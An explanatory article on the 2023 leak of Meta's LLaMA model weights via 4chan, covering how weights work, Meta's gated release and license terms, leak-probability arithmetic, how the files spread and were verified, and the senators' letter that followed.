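# The March 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA weights and the Senate letter that followed

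## LLaMA, its weights and the events of February to July 2023

LLaMA (Large Language Model Meta AI) is a family of four language models that Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced on 24 February 2023. A language model is a program that takes text and predicts what comes next. Meta offered the trained models to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, a user of the message board 4chan posted a link that let anybody download them. In June, two US senators wrote to Meta to ask how it had weighed the risk of such a leak beforehand. In July, Meta released a successor, Llama 2, on much looser terms.

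People downloaded a set of very large files full of numbers. Most of the later argument depends on what those files allow their holder to do.

### What weights are

A model like LLaMA generates text through a long series of arithmetic operations. The program cuts the input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It passes these lists through a stack of layers (32 in the smallest LLaMA, 80 in the largest), and each layer combines them with fixed numbers of its own. The last layer produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the process.

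The fixed numbers are the weights, also called parameters. They start out random. During training, the model predicts the next token in a huge quantity of text, and the training program adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Everything the model learns is stored in the weights.

Meta withheld very little else. It published the code for running LLaMA under an open-source license, and *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) describes the number and width of the layers, the training settings and the mix of training text. Someone with the code and the paper but not the weights would still have had to train the model, which was expensive. Developing the models occupied 2,048 of Nvidia's A100 GPUs, specialized processors used in AI, for about five months by the paper's estimate, while copying the finished weights takes only as long as a large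 download.

LLaMA stored each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number, which takes up two bytes. (*llama 65b GGUF*, a page offering converted copies on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes Meta's original as "fp16".) The largest model, with 65.2 billion weights, therefore takes up about 130 gigabytes. The smallest, with 6.7 billion, takes up about 13 and fits on a cheap USB stick. All four together come to roughly 235 gigabytes, close to the 240-gigabyte download in the programmer Simon Willison's installation notes, *Running LLaMA 7B and 13B on a 64GB M2 MacBook Pro*. A model's file size is also a rough minimum for the memory needed to run it, because the program normally loads all the weights at once. Quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits, reduces both the file size and the memory needed but lowers quality somewhat.

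Most people who use a language model have API access rather than a copy of its weights. They send text to the developer's servers, and the servers send text back. (An API, or application programming interface, is the channel through which one program makes requests of another.) This leaves the developer with a lot of control, as with OpenAI's GPT-4, which came out on 14 March 2023. The launch announcement, *GPT-4*, told developers to join a waitlist. It gave default limits of 200 requests and 40,000 tokens a minute, a price per thousand tokens, and a date in June until which OpenAI would support that first version. OpenAI could also watch for abuse and retrain the model to refuse more requests.

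None of this works on someone who has the file. They can run the model unmonitored on their own machine, even if the developer later wants to stop them. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, to add new skills or remove its tendency to refuse requests. Just before LLaMA appeared, Solaiman (2023) noted in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that a developer can track API users and limit their requests, whereas a downloadable model is hard to track and its safety controls, such as content filters, are easier to disable.

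API access isn't fully secure either. Solaiman points out that people can attack a model through queries alone, and that outsiders had worked out the sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models through the API. But a developer can respond to problems it notices on its own servers. In *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, Willison (2023) called the control that companies had held until then "a thin layer of defence", and considered it gone once people could run such models at home.

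### The four models and what they could do

Meta named the models by their approximate size in billions of weights. The figures below come from Touvron and colleagues, except for the file sizes, which are the number of weights times two bytes. MMLU is a test covering 57 academic and professional subjects, with four options per question, so blind guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Weights | Training tokens | File size | GPU-hours of training | MMLU score |
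|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 6.7 billion | 1.0 trillion | 13 GB | 82,432 | 35.1% |
| LLaMA-13B | 13.0 billion | 1.0 trillion | 26 GB | 135,168 | 46.9% |
| LLaMA-33B | 32.5 billion | 1.4 trillion | 65 GB | 530,432 | 57.8% |
| LLaMA-65B | 65.2 billion | 1.4 trillion | 130 GB | 1,022,362 | 63.4% |

Meta trained these models on an unusually large amount of text for their size. Research from 2022 on how to get the best model from a fixed training budget had recommended about 200 billion tokens for a model with 10 billion weights. Touvron and colleagues objected that this ignores the cost of running the model. A smaller model trained for longer may cost more to train to a given standard, but it is cheaper to run. They found that the 7-billion-weight model was still improving after a trillion tokens. They used only publicly available text, about two thirds of it from a general crawl of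 the web, with smaller shares from sources such as Wikipedia, books and computer code.

Meta's headline claim was that LLaMA-13B beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on most benchmarks. The paper's tables support this, though the margins vary a lot. LLaMA-13B won five of the seven common-sense reasoning tests with a score for both models. It led by 78.1 to 60.5 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but by only 79.2 to 78.9 on HellaSwag, which asks for the likeliest continuation of an everyday scene. GPT-3 stayed slightly ahead on PIQA (physical common sense) and OpenBookQA (elementary science). On MMLU, LLaMA-13B led by 46.9 to 43.9. *Runaway LLaMA*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that LLaMA outperformed GPT-3 "on all tasks", which is wrong for the 13-billion model.

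The comparison calls for some caution. Touvron and colleagues took their rivals' scores from the rivals' own papers, so the testing conditions may not have matched exactly. More importantly, the GPT-3 in the comparison was the original 2020 model, and by 2023 the public knew OpenAI's work through ChatGPT, which ran on the newer GPT-3.5. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) puts GPT-3.5 at 70.0% on MMLU, ahead of even the largest LLaMA, so beating GPT-3 did not make LLaMA as good as ChatGPT. The report puts GPT-4 at 86.4%, which left LLaMA well behind the best available model within three weeks of its announcement.

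LLaMA mattered because it needed much less hardware than GPT-3. At two bytes per weight, GPT-3 would fill 350 gigabytes, more than four of the largest A100 GPUs can hold, and Willison wrote that an A100-class GPU cost more than $8,000. LLaMA-13B ran on a single GPU of an older type. By 11 March Willison had a quantized copy working on a laptop, which he had expected to be years away. He wrote that dozens of open language models already existed, but none had been at once easy to run at home, about as capable as GPT-3 and open enough to tinker with.

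LLaMA is a very weak model by the standards of late 2026. Meta trained its 2024 model, Llama 3, on about ten times as much text, and in April 2026 it replaced the Llama models in its own chatbots with Muse Spark. Any claim about what the leak made possible must be compared with what else people could obtain in the spring of 2023.

All four LLaMA models were base models, which means that Meta had trained them only to continue text. A base model asked for the capital of France may answer Paris, or it may continue with four more quiz questions, since text like that is common on the web. OpenAI similarly says that its base version of GPT-4 needs careful prompting "to even know that it should answer the questions". Chatbots acquire their conversational behavior, including refusals, through later training on examples and human ratings. LLaMA had no such training, so there were no refusals for anyone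 to remove. The lack of training also made it awkward to use, but a little fine-tuning could improve it. In a single experiment, Touvron and colleagues briefly fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter model on instructions and raised its MMLU score from 63.4% to 68.9%.

### How developers released their models in early 2023

Meta had several precedents to choose from. Solaiman, who worked at Hugging Face, arranged them on a scale from fully closed to fully open. At the closed end were models such as DeepMind's Gopher, which nobody outside the company could use. Next came staged release, which OpenAI used in 2019 to put out GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. Then came hosted models, which people could use only through a website or an API, followed by models they could download. At the open end were models whose training data and other components were also public. Developers can separately choose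 whether to vet users of a website, an API or a download.

GPT-4 was available only on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI withheld even the model's size and training method, citing competition and safety. In July 2023, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability*, the company opened the API to all existing developers with a record of successful payments. This widened access considerably, but OpenAI still did not release the weights.

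Models with open weights were at the other end. Anyone may download such weights, whether or not the license and training data meet definitions of open source. EleutherAI, a research collective, had released GPT-NeoX-20B in this way in 2022. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) argued that keeping weights private is not enough to prevent misuse and mostly hampers researchers outside the few organizations that own large models. BigScience, another collaboration, trained BLOOM, a model of 176 billion weights, on a French public supercomputer. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (*BLOOM*, 2022) wanted to open up a field in which well-funded organizations built most of the large models and often kept them from the public. They published the weights under a "Responsible AI License", which lets anyone download the model but forbids certain uses.

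Before the leak, people could already download large language models to their own computers, but these were either worse than LLaMA or much harder to run. GPT-NeoX-20B scored 33.6% on MMLU in the comparison by Touvron and colleagues, below the smallest LLaMA, which is a third of its size. BLOOM would take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, as much as GPT-3.

Meta had earlier taken a middle course with OPT, a family of models released in May 2022 and built to roughly match GPT-3. It made every version up to 66 billion weights available but gave the largest, OPT-175B, only to researchers who requested it (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022, *OPT*). OPT-175B was a gated release, meaning that the developer gives the weights only to approved applicants who accept a license.

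With LLaMA, Meta again released weights only to approved researchers, and it described who was eligible in almost the same words as the year before. This time the restriction covered all four sizes, including the smallest, which fits on a USB stick. Meta wrote in *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) that it was "publicly releasing" LLaMA, but only the code and the paper were public. Further down, it said it would grant access to the weights case by case, under a noncommercial license.

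Solaiman had judged this combination of gate and download "unreliable as a technical mechanism", because a developer cannot fully monitor whether approved users pass the files on, though the gate is still a barrier. In a recent example from 2022, Stability AI let people use its image generator Stable Diffusion on hosted servers before releasing the weights, and the weights leaked after 12 days.

### Chronology

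- 24 February 2023: Meta announced LLaMA and began taking applications for the weights.
- 3 March 2023: A 4chan user posted a torrent, a form of file sharing in which downloaders also upload to one another, containing the weights.
- 6 March 2023: Meta filed takedown requests against copies on Hugging Face, which removed them.
- 20 March 2023: Meta sent the code-hosting site GitHub a copyright notice about a script that downloaded the weights, and GitHub complied the next day.
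- 6 June 2023: Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the leak.
- 18 July 2023: Meta released Llama 2, which *Llama 2* (2023) describes in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, each with a version fine-tuned for chat, under a license that allows most commercial use.

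## Deciding who may have the weights: Meta's access rules

In the week between the announcement and the leak, the only authorized way to get LLaMA's weights was to ask Meta for them.

### From the application form to the download

Applicants requested the weights through a Google form, which Touvron and colleagues linked to in the instructions published with the code and in the research paper. Meta's announcement had listed the eligible applicants as academic researchers, people affiliated with organizations in government, civil society and academia, and industry research laboratories, anywhere in the world. The list did not include hobbyists or companies without a research lab. Meta then decided each application individually.

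A successful applicant got an email with links to the model files and to the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. These links were signed URLs, web addresses with an attached code that the server accepts as proof of permission. The applicant pasted the address into a short script that came with the source code, and the script fetched the files. The server doesn't check who is using a signed URL, so anyone who receives a forwarded link can use it until it expires or the developer disables it. At least one applicant's link became public.

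It is much less clear how carefully Meta vetted people. A *New York Times* report from May 2023, republished by the NZ Herald, says only that people gave Meta their email address and could download the model once the company had vetted them. Stanford University was among the approved recipients, according to VentureBeat's *Meta reportedly making LLaMA commercially available despite lawmaker inquiries*. If Meta mainly checked for a university email address, a great many students could have passed. The two senators who wrote to Zuckerberg in June said the vetting and safeguards "appear to have been minimal", according to *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), a press release from Hawley's office. The release's evidence is that the model appeared online within days, but that can happen even under careful vetting if there are enough recipients.

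Meta (2023) said in July, when it announced Llama 2, that it had received more than 100,000 requests for the first model. *The New York Times* gave the same figure in December 2023 and put the number of recipients at 4,000. If both numbers cover the same months, Meta granted fewer than one request in 25. This doesn't show that the vetting was strict, since many requests may have come from ineligible people or gone unanswered. The number of people who had the weights when they leaked on 3 March was probably well below 4,000, because Meta told Reuters a few days later that it would continue releasing its tools to approved researchers (Nellis, *Meta will keep releasing AI tools despite leak claims*).

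### What recipients agreed to

Recipients also had to accept a license. An undated copy of Meta's *LLaMA License Agreement* is on a website of the software company Wind River. Its main terms match what Meta announced in February 2023, but the copy does not prove that the first applicants accepted exactly this wording. Arguments that depend on a single word, including some below, therefore deserve caution.

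People accepted the license by clicking "I Accept" or by using the software. They could accept it for themselves or, if they had the authority, for their employer. One acceptance could cover a whole laboratory, so many more people than the 4,000 recipients might have had access to the files.

The license's main grant allowed recipients to "reproduce, distribute, and create derivative works of the Software" for their own non-commercial research. Meta could revoke this permission, and recipients could not transfer it or sublicense it (grant the same rights to somebody else) without Meta's written consent. Any attempt to do so without that consent was void and ended the recipient's own license.

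"Distribute" is an odd word in a license for weights that Meta wanted to keep among approved people, but it seems deliberate, because a later clause requires anyone who distributes copies to attach the license and a copyright notice. Most likely, a recipient could give a copy to, say, a collaborator on the same project, but could not give that collaborator any rights. The collaborator would need permission from Meta, or might count as having accepted the license by using the files. Apart from export and sanctions rules, the license doesn't list who may receive a copy or limit copies to people Meta has approved.

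Posting the weights on 4chan would still have breached the license on almost any reading, since it is hard to call that the poster's own research. Recipients also promised not to "permit, assist or cause" third parties to use the software in forbidden ways, and an anonymous public download plainly helps them do so. A researcher who put the files and the license on an open server so that others could replicate an experiment would have had a better argument.

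The license has no confidentiality clause. Recipients did not promise to store the files securely, to limit who in their lab could open them, or to tell Meta if they lost control of a copy.

A second problem is the definition of "Software", which covers any "computer program, algorithm, source code, object code, or software" that Meta makes available under the license. The list omits weights, and a file of learned numbers is not obviously any of those things, so somebody accused of a breach could argue that the restrictions never applied to the weights.

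I don't think that argument is very strong.

Meta released its code under the GPL 3.0, an open-source license that permits commercial use, according to a copy listed by Ecosyste.ms, a catalog of research software. Approved applicants also received the weights and the tokenizer. If "Software" in the research license did not include the weights, the license would have governed almost nothing, and a court would probably hesitate to read it that way. For Llama 2, Meta switched to the term "Llama Materials".

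The forbidden uses were:

- commercial or production purposes
- military purposes and nuclear technology
- surveillance, including research on surveillance
- biometric processing
- anything that infringes other people's rights or breaks the law

These limits also applied to "any data produced by the Software", so recipients could not sell text that LLaMA had written. The license did not name spam or disinformation, although neither would normally qualify as non-commercial research. Recipients could use LLaMA in ways that could lead to serious injury or damage, at their own risk and with suitable precautions, and they agreed to cover Meta's losses if somebody sued.

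A breach ended the license automatically, and Meta could also end it at any time by giving notice. The termination clause did not require licensees to delete the files, so someone whose license had ended would have lost the right to use the weights but still had a working copy.

Meta would then have had to sue under California law. David Evan Harris, a former research manager for responsible AI at Meta, said of the restrictions on Llama 2, "The threat of lawsuit is the enforcement." Nover, in *Why Meta opened up*, adds that this threat might deter big rivals but is unlikely to stop criminals or hostile foreign actors. The threat also depends on Meta being able to identify the person to sue, and on the license binding that person. It is doubtful that the license binds someone who downloads a leaked copy without accepting it.

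### How Meta settled on a gate

Meta's executives disagreed about whether to release LLaMA. According to the *Times* account of December 2023, legal and policy staff objected, the chief legal officer warned about regulators, and Zuckerberg made the decision in late January, about a month before the announcement. Nover's shorter account may well draw on the same reporting. In it, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed an open release, and the lawyers replied that criminals and foreign adversaries might use the model and that regulators would hold this against Meta. Zuckerberg sided with LeCun. OpenAI was getting most of the attention at the time, and Meta wanted to attract talent and investors.

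LeCun later told the *Financial Times* that he had agreed to build a language model for Meta only if it would be open source and free, Futurism reports. He won the argument over whether to release the weights, and the February release was free. But it wasn't open source, because Meta required people to apply for the weights and banned commercial use.

In November 2022, Meta openly released Galactica, a language model trained on scientific texts, with a public demo. It generated fake research papers, including ones on the benefits of eating crushed glass, and Meta took the demo down after three days of criticism. Goldman (2024) writes in *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* that this backlash made the company cautious about LLaMA. When someone asked on X why access to LLaMA was restricted, LeCun answered that the last time Meta made a language model available to everyone,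 "people threw vitriol at our face".

Meta's official reason was different. Its announcement said it had chosen a noncommercial research license "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse". To avoid another Galactica, it might be enough to keep out casual users who would post embarrassing screenshots, and an application form does that fairly well. Preventing misuse is much harder, because the restrictions have to keep out every determined person for as long as the model is worth having. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, later told Goldman that the attempt to keep LLaMA behind closed doors "felt a bit like Swiss cheese".

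### The chance of a leak among 4,000 recipients

Simple arithmetic shows how hard it is. The probabilities are illustrative because nobody knows how likely a typical recipient was to leak the weights.

Suppose that each of *n* recipients leaks with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that all of them keep the files private is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The table gives this chance for several group sizes, including 100,000, the number of recipients if Meta had approved every request.

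| Recipients | *p* = 1 in 1,000 | *p* = 1 in 10,000 | *p* = 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 4,000 | 98% | 33% | 3.9% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% |

With 4,000 recipients, a leak is close to certain even if 999 people in every 1,000 can be trusted. Keeping the chance below 10% would require *p* to be less than about 1 in 38,000. It's hard to imagine an application form that could select people that reliably, especially since *p* includes accidents, such as a badly configured server or a stolen password, as well as deliberate leaks. *p* also grows the longer people hold the files, because they have more chances to lose them.

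The calculation treats all recipients as equally risky, which they surely weren't. Suppose 3,990 of them each have a 1-in-100,000 chance of leaking, and the other ten each have a 1-in-20 chance. The overall chance of a leak is then about 42%, but it drops to about 4% without those ten people. Vetting can therefore greatly reduce the risk if it identifies the few reckless applicants, but it does little if it only makes everyone fill in a longer form.

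Assuming independence also leaves out the fact that recipients influence one another and respond to the same events. If a campaign for open AI catches on, many of them may become more willing to leak at the same time. With 4,000 recipients and an average *p* of 1 in 10,000, the probability of at least one leak is 33% if recipients act independently. If there is instead an even chance that nobody leaks and an even chance that *p* doubles for everyone, the probability falls to about 28%, because the leaks are concentrated in the second case. This is little comfort to a developer, since the first leak does nearly all of the damage to secrecy.

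Fewer people held the weights on 3 March than the 4,000 in this example, so either Meta was unlucky or *p* was fairly high. A single leak can't show which, so it is weak evidence of careless vetting. The senators' word "minimal" needs more support than the speed of the leak.

### Other ways to give researchers access

Meta could have kept the weights on its own servers, or handed them out differently. Each option would have made some research harder.

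| Method | Protection | Research it prevents or hampers |
|---|---|---|
| API | Nobody outside receives the weights, and Meta can cut off a user | Studying the model's internal workings, altering it, repeating an experiment after Meta changes the model |
| Hosted sandbox | Researchers work on the weights without taking them away | Work with data that cannot leave an institution, tests on ordinary home hardware |
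| Fewer recipients | A lower chance of a leak, but no control after one | All work on the weights by people left out |
| Marked copies | A leaker is easier to identify, which may deter some people | Almost none |

An API would have been enough for much of the work Meta wanted to encourage. Measuring how often a model produces toxic or false statements, for example, mostly requires its outputs. But Meta also wanted outside researchers to understand how and why such models work, and advertised the smaller ones as easier to retrain. That work requires seeing the numbers passed between the layers and changing the weights. *Strategies for Responsible AI Dissemination* says closed access creates an "epistemic inequality" in favor of AI companies with large resources, which can study their models in ways that outsiders can't.

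A hosted sandbox would have met part of this need. Researchers would log in to Meta's machines, run their own code on the weights and take away only their results. But someone could hide pieces of the weights in those results. If Meta let each user export 100 megabytes a day, one person could copy the smallest model, at 13 gigabytes, in 130 days, or in about a month after quantizing it to four bits per weight. Ten people could copy the quantized version in a few days. To prevent this, Meta would have had to inspect exports or keep them very small.

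Sandboxes are expensive as well. Touvron and colleagues gave instructions for running the largest model split across eight GPUs. If one in 20 of the 4,000 recipients were running it at any moment, Meta would have needed 1,600 GPUs, close to the 2,048 it had used to develop LLaMA. With downloads, recipients paid for their own hardware and didn't have to show Meta their unfinished experiments, which matters to anyone whose findings might embarrass the company.

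Cutting the number of recipients is the simplest change. If each person had a 1-in-1,000 chance of leaking the weights, going from 4,000 recipients to 100 would lower the chance of a leak from 98% to under 10%, as the table of probabilities shows. But it would also have defeated much of the purpose of the release. According to CyberScoop, Meta wanted to reach beyond the privileged researchers who had relationships with companies like OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, and a list of 100 names would probably have contained many of the same people. Meta could instead have split access by model size, as it had done with OPT the year before, and restricted only the 65-billion-parameter model to a short list.

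Marking each recipient's copy would have had almost no effect on legitimate research. Before sending the files, the developer makes tiny changes to a few of the weights, in a different pattern for each recipient, and records who got which pattern. If a copy appears online, the developer compares it with the record to identify the recipient. Twelve binary digits are enough to tell 4,096 recipients apart, so the mark can be very small, and the developer can repeat it many times across the file in case parts of the file are damaged.

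Such a mark does not stop a leak. A careful leaker can attack it by quantizing or fine-tuning the model, which may blur the pattern, or by comparing copies with another recipient to see where they differ. The mark also identifies only the recipient whose copy leaked, and someone else may have stolen the files and leaked them. Still, it would have given recipients a reason to be careful that the license alone did not.

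Other research on tracing models deals with a different problem. *Mark Your LLM* (2025) proposes watermarks for detecting misuse of open models, either infringement of the developer's intellectual property or use of the model to generate a given text. *The Challenge of Identifying the Origin of Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025) covers how to identify the model behind an online service. These methods could help Meta show that a company was secretly selling access to LLaMA, but they would not reveal which recipient had leaked it unless each copy carried its own mark.

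### Whether the gate was worth having

After the leak, Meta defended its approach in a statement to Reuters, quoted by Nellis. It said that some people had tried to get around the approval process, but that the strategy still allowed it to "balance responsibility and openness". This defense has some merit, because approved researchers got the actual weights, which OpenAI and Google were not offering for their leading models, and Meta kept a legal claim against anyone who built a business on the weights. A company with lawyers and a reputation to protect has good reason to respect a noncommercial license even when the files are easy to download.

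The license restrained at least one recipient. *Runaway LLaMA* reported that Stanford researchers fine-tuned LLaMA into a model called Alpaca, then held back the new weights while they discussed the matter with Meta. But the article argues that such rules restrain conscientious researchers and not bad actors, who use the leaked copy. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of models released under a standard open-source license, similarly argues that people who intend to misuse a model may ignore use restrictions in its license, while everyone else has to spend time working out what the license permits.

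This objection is strongest once the weights have leaked. Until then, restricting access also keeps the model from people who would ignore the license. The value of that delay depends on how long it lasts and what those people could have done with the model during it. LLaMA's weights leaked after a week. A longer delay might have been useful if Meta or anyone else had needed time to prepare defenses, for example against automated spam.

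LeCun doubted that the effort should go into restricting models. "You can't prevent people from creating nonsense or dangerous information or whatever," he told the *Times* in the May 2023 report that the NZ Herald carried, but he said social networks could stop it from spreading. Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research at Google, wanted companies to think harder about possible misuse before giving away the details of their technology. LeCun's argument works better for propaganda, which needs an audience, than for a fraudulent email, which needs only one recipient and may never pass through a social network.

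## How the weights left Meta's control and spread

LLaMA's weights first became public on 4chan's technology board, in a long-running thread where people tested how well the latest chatbots could role-play. A user going by "llamanon" posted a torrent link there, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan*. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called this the first public leak of a major technology firm's proprietary AI model.

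### The first post and the first copies

The post is usually dated to Friday, 3 March, as in The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* and CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. But Analytics India Magazine, the only one of the three to give a time, puts it at about 9:45 p.m. Indian time on Thursday (16:15 UTC on 2 March). Time zones don't explain the difference, because it was still Thursday morning in the United States, where The Verge and CyberScoop are based.

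The first post probably went up on 2 March, and the American outlets may have counted from the day the link spread beyond 4chan. This isn't certain, because the Indian article is unreliable on at least one other point. It says even the smallest LLaMA beat GPT-3, which Meta claimed only for the 13-billion-parameter model.

According to the same article, llamanon released only the 7- and 65-billion-parameter models, but a torrent with all four sizes was circulating by the night of 4 March. A torrent's identifier depends on the exact files inside, so nobody can add models to an existing one. If the article is right, there must have been at least two torrents, and CyberScoop found several a few days later. Llamanon's *LLaMA INT8 Inference guide*, first published on 4 March and edited the next day, points to the four-model torrent. Llamanon most likely released two sizes first and then the full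 set.

Someone soon posted the link on Meta's own GitHub page in a pull request, a proposal to change a project's files that the owner can accept or ignore. They jokingly proposed saving bandwidth by adding the torrent to the instructions that sent applicants to the Google form. 80 Level's *Meta's AI Language Model LLaMA Gets Leaked* treats this person as the leaker, but anybody who had seen the 4chan thread could have written the request.

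On 4 March another pull request proposed links to copies on Hugging Face. These were easier to get than the torrent because people could download them from a website without special software. They were also easier to remove, and Hugging Face took them down on 6 March at Meta's request. By then people had been running the model for at least two days. gHacks' *Brace for impact* reproduces a tweet of 4 March in which a user reported finishing the torrent and loading the smallest model.

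### The download link inside the torrent

Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher, found a faster way to get the files. He posts on GitHub as shawwn and published the full text of his 6 March interview with The Verge there.

Presser started the torrent and saw that it would take more than 16 hours. While he waited, he looked through the files that had already arrived and found a download script containing the leaker's personal link, the signed web address that Meta sent to each approved applicant. The link still worked, so he downloaded the models directly from Meta's servers and was experimenting with them within about half an hour.

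Presser then announced the link on Twitter and posted a script on GitHub that used it. Meta disabled the link within about two hours. He noted the closure in *llama-dl*, writing as shawwn, at 2:43 a.m. Chicago time on Sunday 5 March (12:43 a.m. in California).

By then he had his own copy. He uploaded it to Cloudflare's R2 storage service and changed the script to download from there. He told The Verge that this took 90 minutes. According to his log, the mirror was working at 3:58 a.m., 75 minutes after the note about the closure, which is consistent with his account if he started about 15 minutes before writing that note.

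Presser chose R2 because Cloudflare, unlike most hosting companies, doesn't charge for outgoing data. At five cents per gigabyte, for example, one download of all four models would have cost him about $12, and a thousand downloads about $12,000. He assumed that thousands of people used the mirror, but the only figure he had was his tweet's view count, more than 140,000.

Presser acknowledged that knowingly using someone else's private link might be illegal. He defended the mirror by arguing that individual hackers should be able to experiment with the same tools as professional researchers, and that determined people could get the model from the torrent anyway. Stella Biderman, the director of EleutherAI, told The Verge that disregarding a developer's good-faith attempt to share its work makes it harder for others to release theirs.

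Presser's second argument is right about determined people, but the mirror also served people who would not have bothered with a torrent. Biderman's concern applies more to llamanon, who broke an agreement with Meta if he or she was the approved applicant, than to Presser, who had made no such agreement.

### Whether the files were genuine

An anonymous download labeled "LLaMA" could have been anything, including malware. The simplest check is its size. Presser listed every file, and the total came to 235,164,838,073 bytes. LLaMA stored each weight in two bytes, so this is enough for about 117.6 billion weights. The sizes in Meta's paper add up to 117.4 billion, and rounding can explain the gap. The check also works for each model separately. (The files call the third model 30B, although the paper calls it 33B.)

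| Model | Weight files | Total bytes | Weights at two bytes each | Weights in Meta's paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 1 | 13,476,939,516 | 6.74 billion | 6.7 billion |
| LLaMA-13B | 2 | 26,032,669,398 | 13.02 billion | 13.0 billion |
| LLaMA-33B | 4 | 65,063,052,396 | 32.53 billion | 32.5 billion |
| LLaMA-65B | 8 | 130,591,675,592 | 65.30 billion | 65.2 billion |

A forger could produce files of the right size. Each model also came with a small checklist file, whose length exactly fits a list of file names and 32-character checksums, which are short codes computed from a file's contents that change if the file changes. But a checklist that arrives with the files can only be used to check that the download is undamaged, because someone who altered the weights could have rewritten the checklist too.

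Presser had a better test, because he had the same models from Meta's server. He pointed a torrent program at those files, and it immediately began sharing them with other users. A torrent includes a checksum for every piece of its contents, and the program checks the files on disk against these checksums before sharing them. The weights on Meta's server were therefore identical to the ones in the torrent. This conclusion depends on Presser's word that the link led to Meta, but the link stopped working soon after he publicized it, as one would expect if Meta controlled it.

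Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, separately compared the leaked version with the official one that Meta distributed and told The Verge that they matched. The article doesn't explain how he compared them. Together with Presser's test, his comparison makes it very likely that the leak was genuine.

Meta said very little about the leak. It refused to answer The Verge's questions about whether the files were authentic and where they had come from, and it did not deny the leak in its response to Vice. In its standard statement, which The Verge attributes to Joelle Pineau, the managing director of Meta AI, Meta said only that some people had "tried" to get around the approval process, not whether anyone had succeeded.

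Meta's lawyers were more explicit in a takedown notice quoted by Vice, which called a user's copy an "unauthorized distribution of Meta Properties". That description would make no sense if the files were fake. In an interview a few months later, Zuckerberg acknowledged that the model had leaked after Meta shared it with so many researchers.

### Copying times and Meta's reaction times

Presser timed two of the downloads on a rented server and estimated the speed of the torrent. The times below for the smallest model are calculated at the same speeds.

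| Where the files came from | Speed | All four models | LLaMA-7B only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked link to Meta's server | 203 MB/s | 19 minutes | 1 minute |
| Presser's mirror | 40 MB/s | 98 minutes (5,892 seconds) | 6 minutes |
| Torrent, 4 March | 11 MB/s | 5.9 hours | 20 minutes |

Most people at home would have gained little from the faster options, because the torrent's 11 megabytes (88 megabits) a second was already near the limit of a 100-megabit broadband connection. The link and the mirror mainly helped people with rented servers, who were also the most likely to have the hardware for the largest model.

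Meta responded two hours after Presser's announcement, which was quick for a Saturday night but long enough for one server to download everything from Meta six times in a row. The link had been in a public torrent since at least 4 March, and possibly since llamanon's first post. If it was in the first post, it worked for more than 64 hours after the leak, and Meta either didn't know or didn't act.

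Meta could easily have prevented this part of the leak by making each link expire after a few hours or after one complete download. Presser would then have had to wait for the torrent, and researchers whose downloads failed would have had to ask for a new link.

None of this would have stopped the torrent. If every complete copy produced one new copy every six hours, one copy would become two after six hours, four after twelve, and 1,024 after 60, so Meta would have had to act within the first few hours to make much difference. Real torrents grow less neatly, because many people stop uploading once they have the files. In *llama-dl*, shawwn asked readers to help keep the torrent going. Under Slashdot's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, one commenter answered "There are now" to another's complaint that nobody was sharing the files.

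The mirror was more vulnerable than the torrent because it relied on one account at one company. Meta's copyright notice against Presser's script is dated 20 March, 15 days after the mirror went up. At 98 minutes a copy, a single server could have downloaded all four models 220 times in that period.

### Whether Meta could identify the leaker

Presser thought the leaker would be easy to identify. He assumed that Meta generated a separate link for each approved applicant and kept a list, so somebody only had to look up the torrent's link on that list. He said he would be "shocked" if Meta didn't track links this way.

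Analytics India Magazine went further, reporting that llamanon had left a unique identifier "in the leaked model" and that this code existed specifically to catch leakers. Both details are doubtful. According to Presser's first-hand account, the link was in a script that came with the weights, so llamanon could have removed it by deleting one small file. And every signed link contains a code, whether or not the sender wants to catch leakers.

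The weights themselves probably carried no hidden mark. If Meta had slightly altered each recipient's copy, Di Ferrante's official copy would have differed from the leaked one, but he found that they matched. The match isn't conclusive, because his method may have been too crude to catch tiny changes, or his official copy may have come through the same leaked link.

Even a perfect match in Meta's records would identify an application rather than a person, since the applicant might have forwarded the link or applied under a false name. If Meta kept server logs, they could have narrowed the possibilities by showing which network addresses had used the link before the leak.

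The link is some evidence against the rumor that a Meta employee leaked the weights. Presser doubted the rumor because Meta sent links like it to outside applicants. An employee with access to the files would not have needed one, but could have used one to pose as an outsider.

Meta does not appear to have said publicly that it identified the leaker. A few days after the post, Analytics India Magazine reported no sign of action against llamanon, whose guide was still being edited almost 14 hours after Meta closed the link. In their June letter, the senators asked how many researchers Meta approved and how it tracked the model's spread, but not who leaked it. Meta may have known and preferred to keep quiet. Suing a researcher would have drawn more attention to the leak and hurt the company's reputation among the people it was trying to win over.

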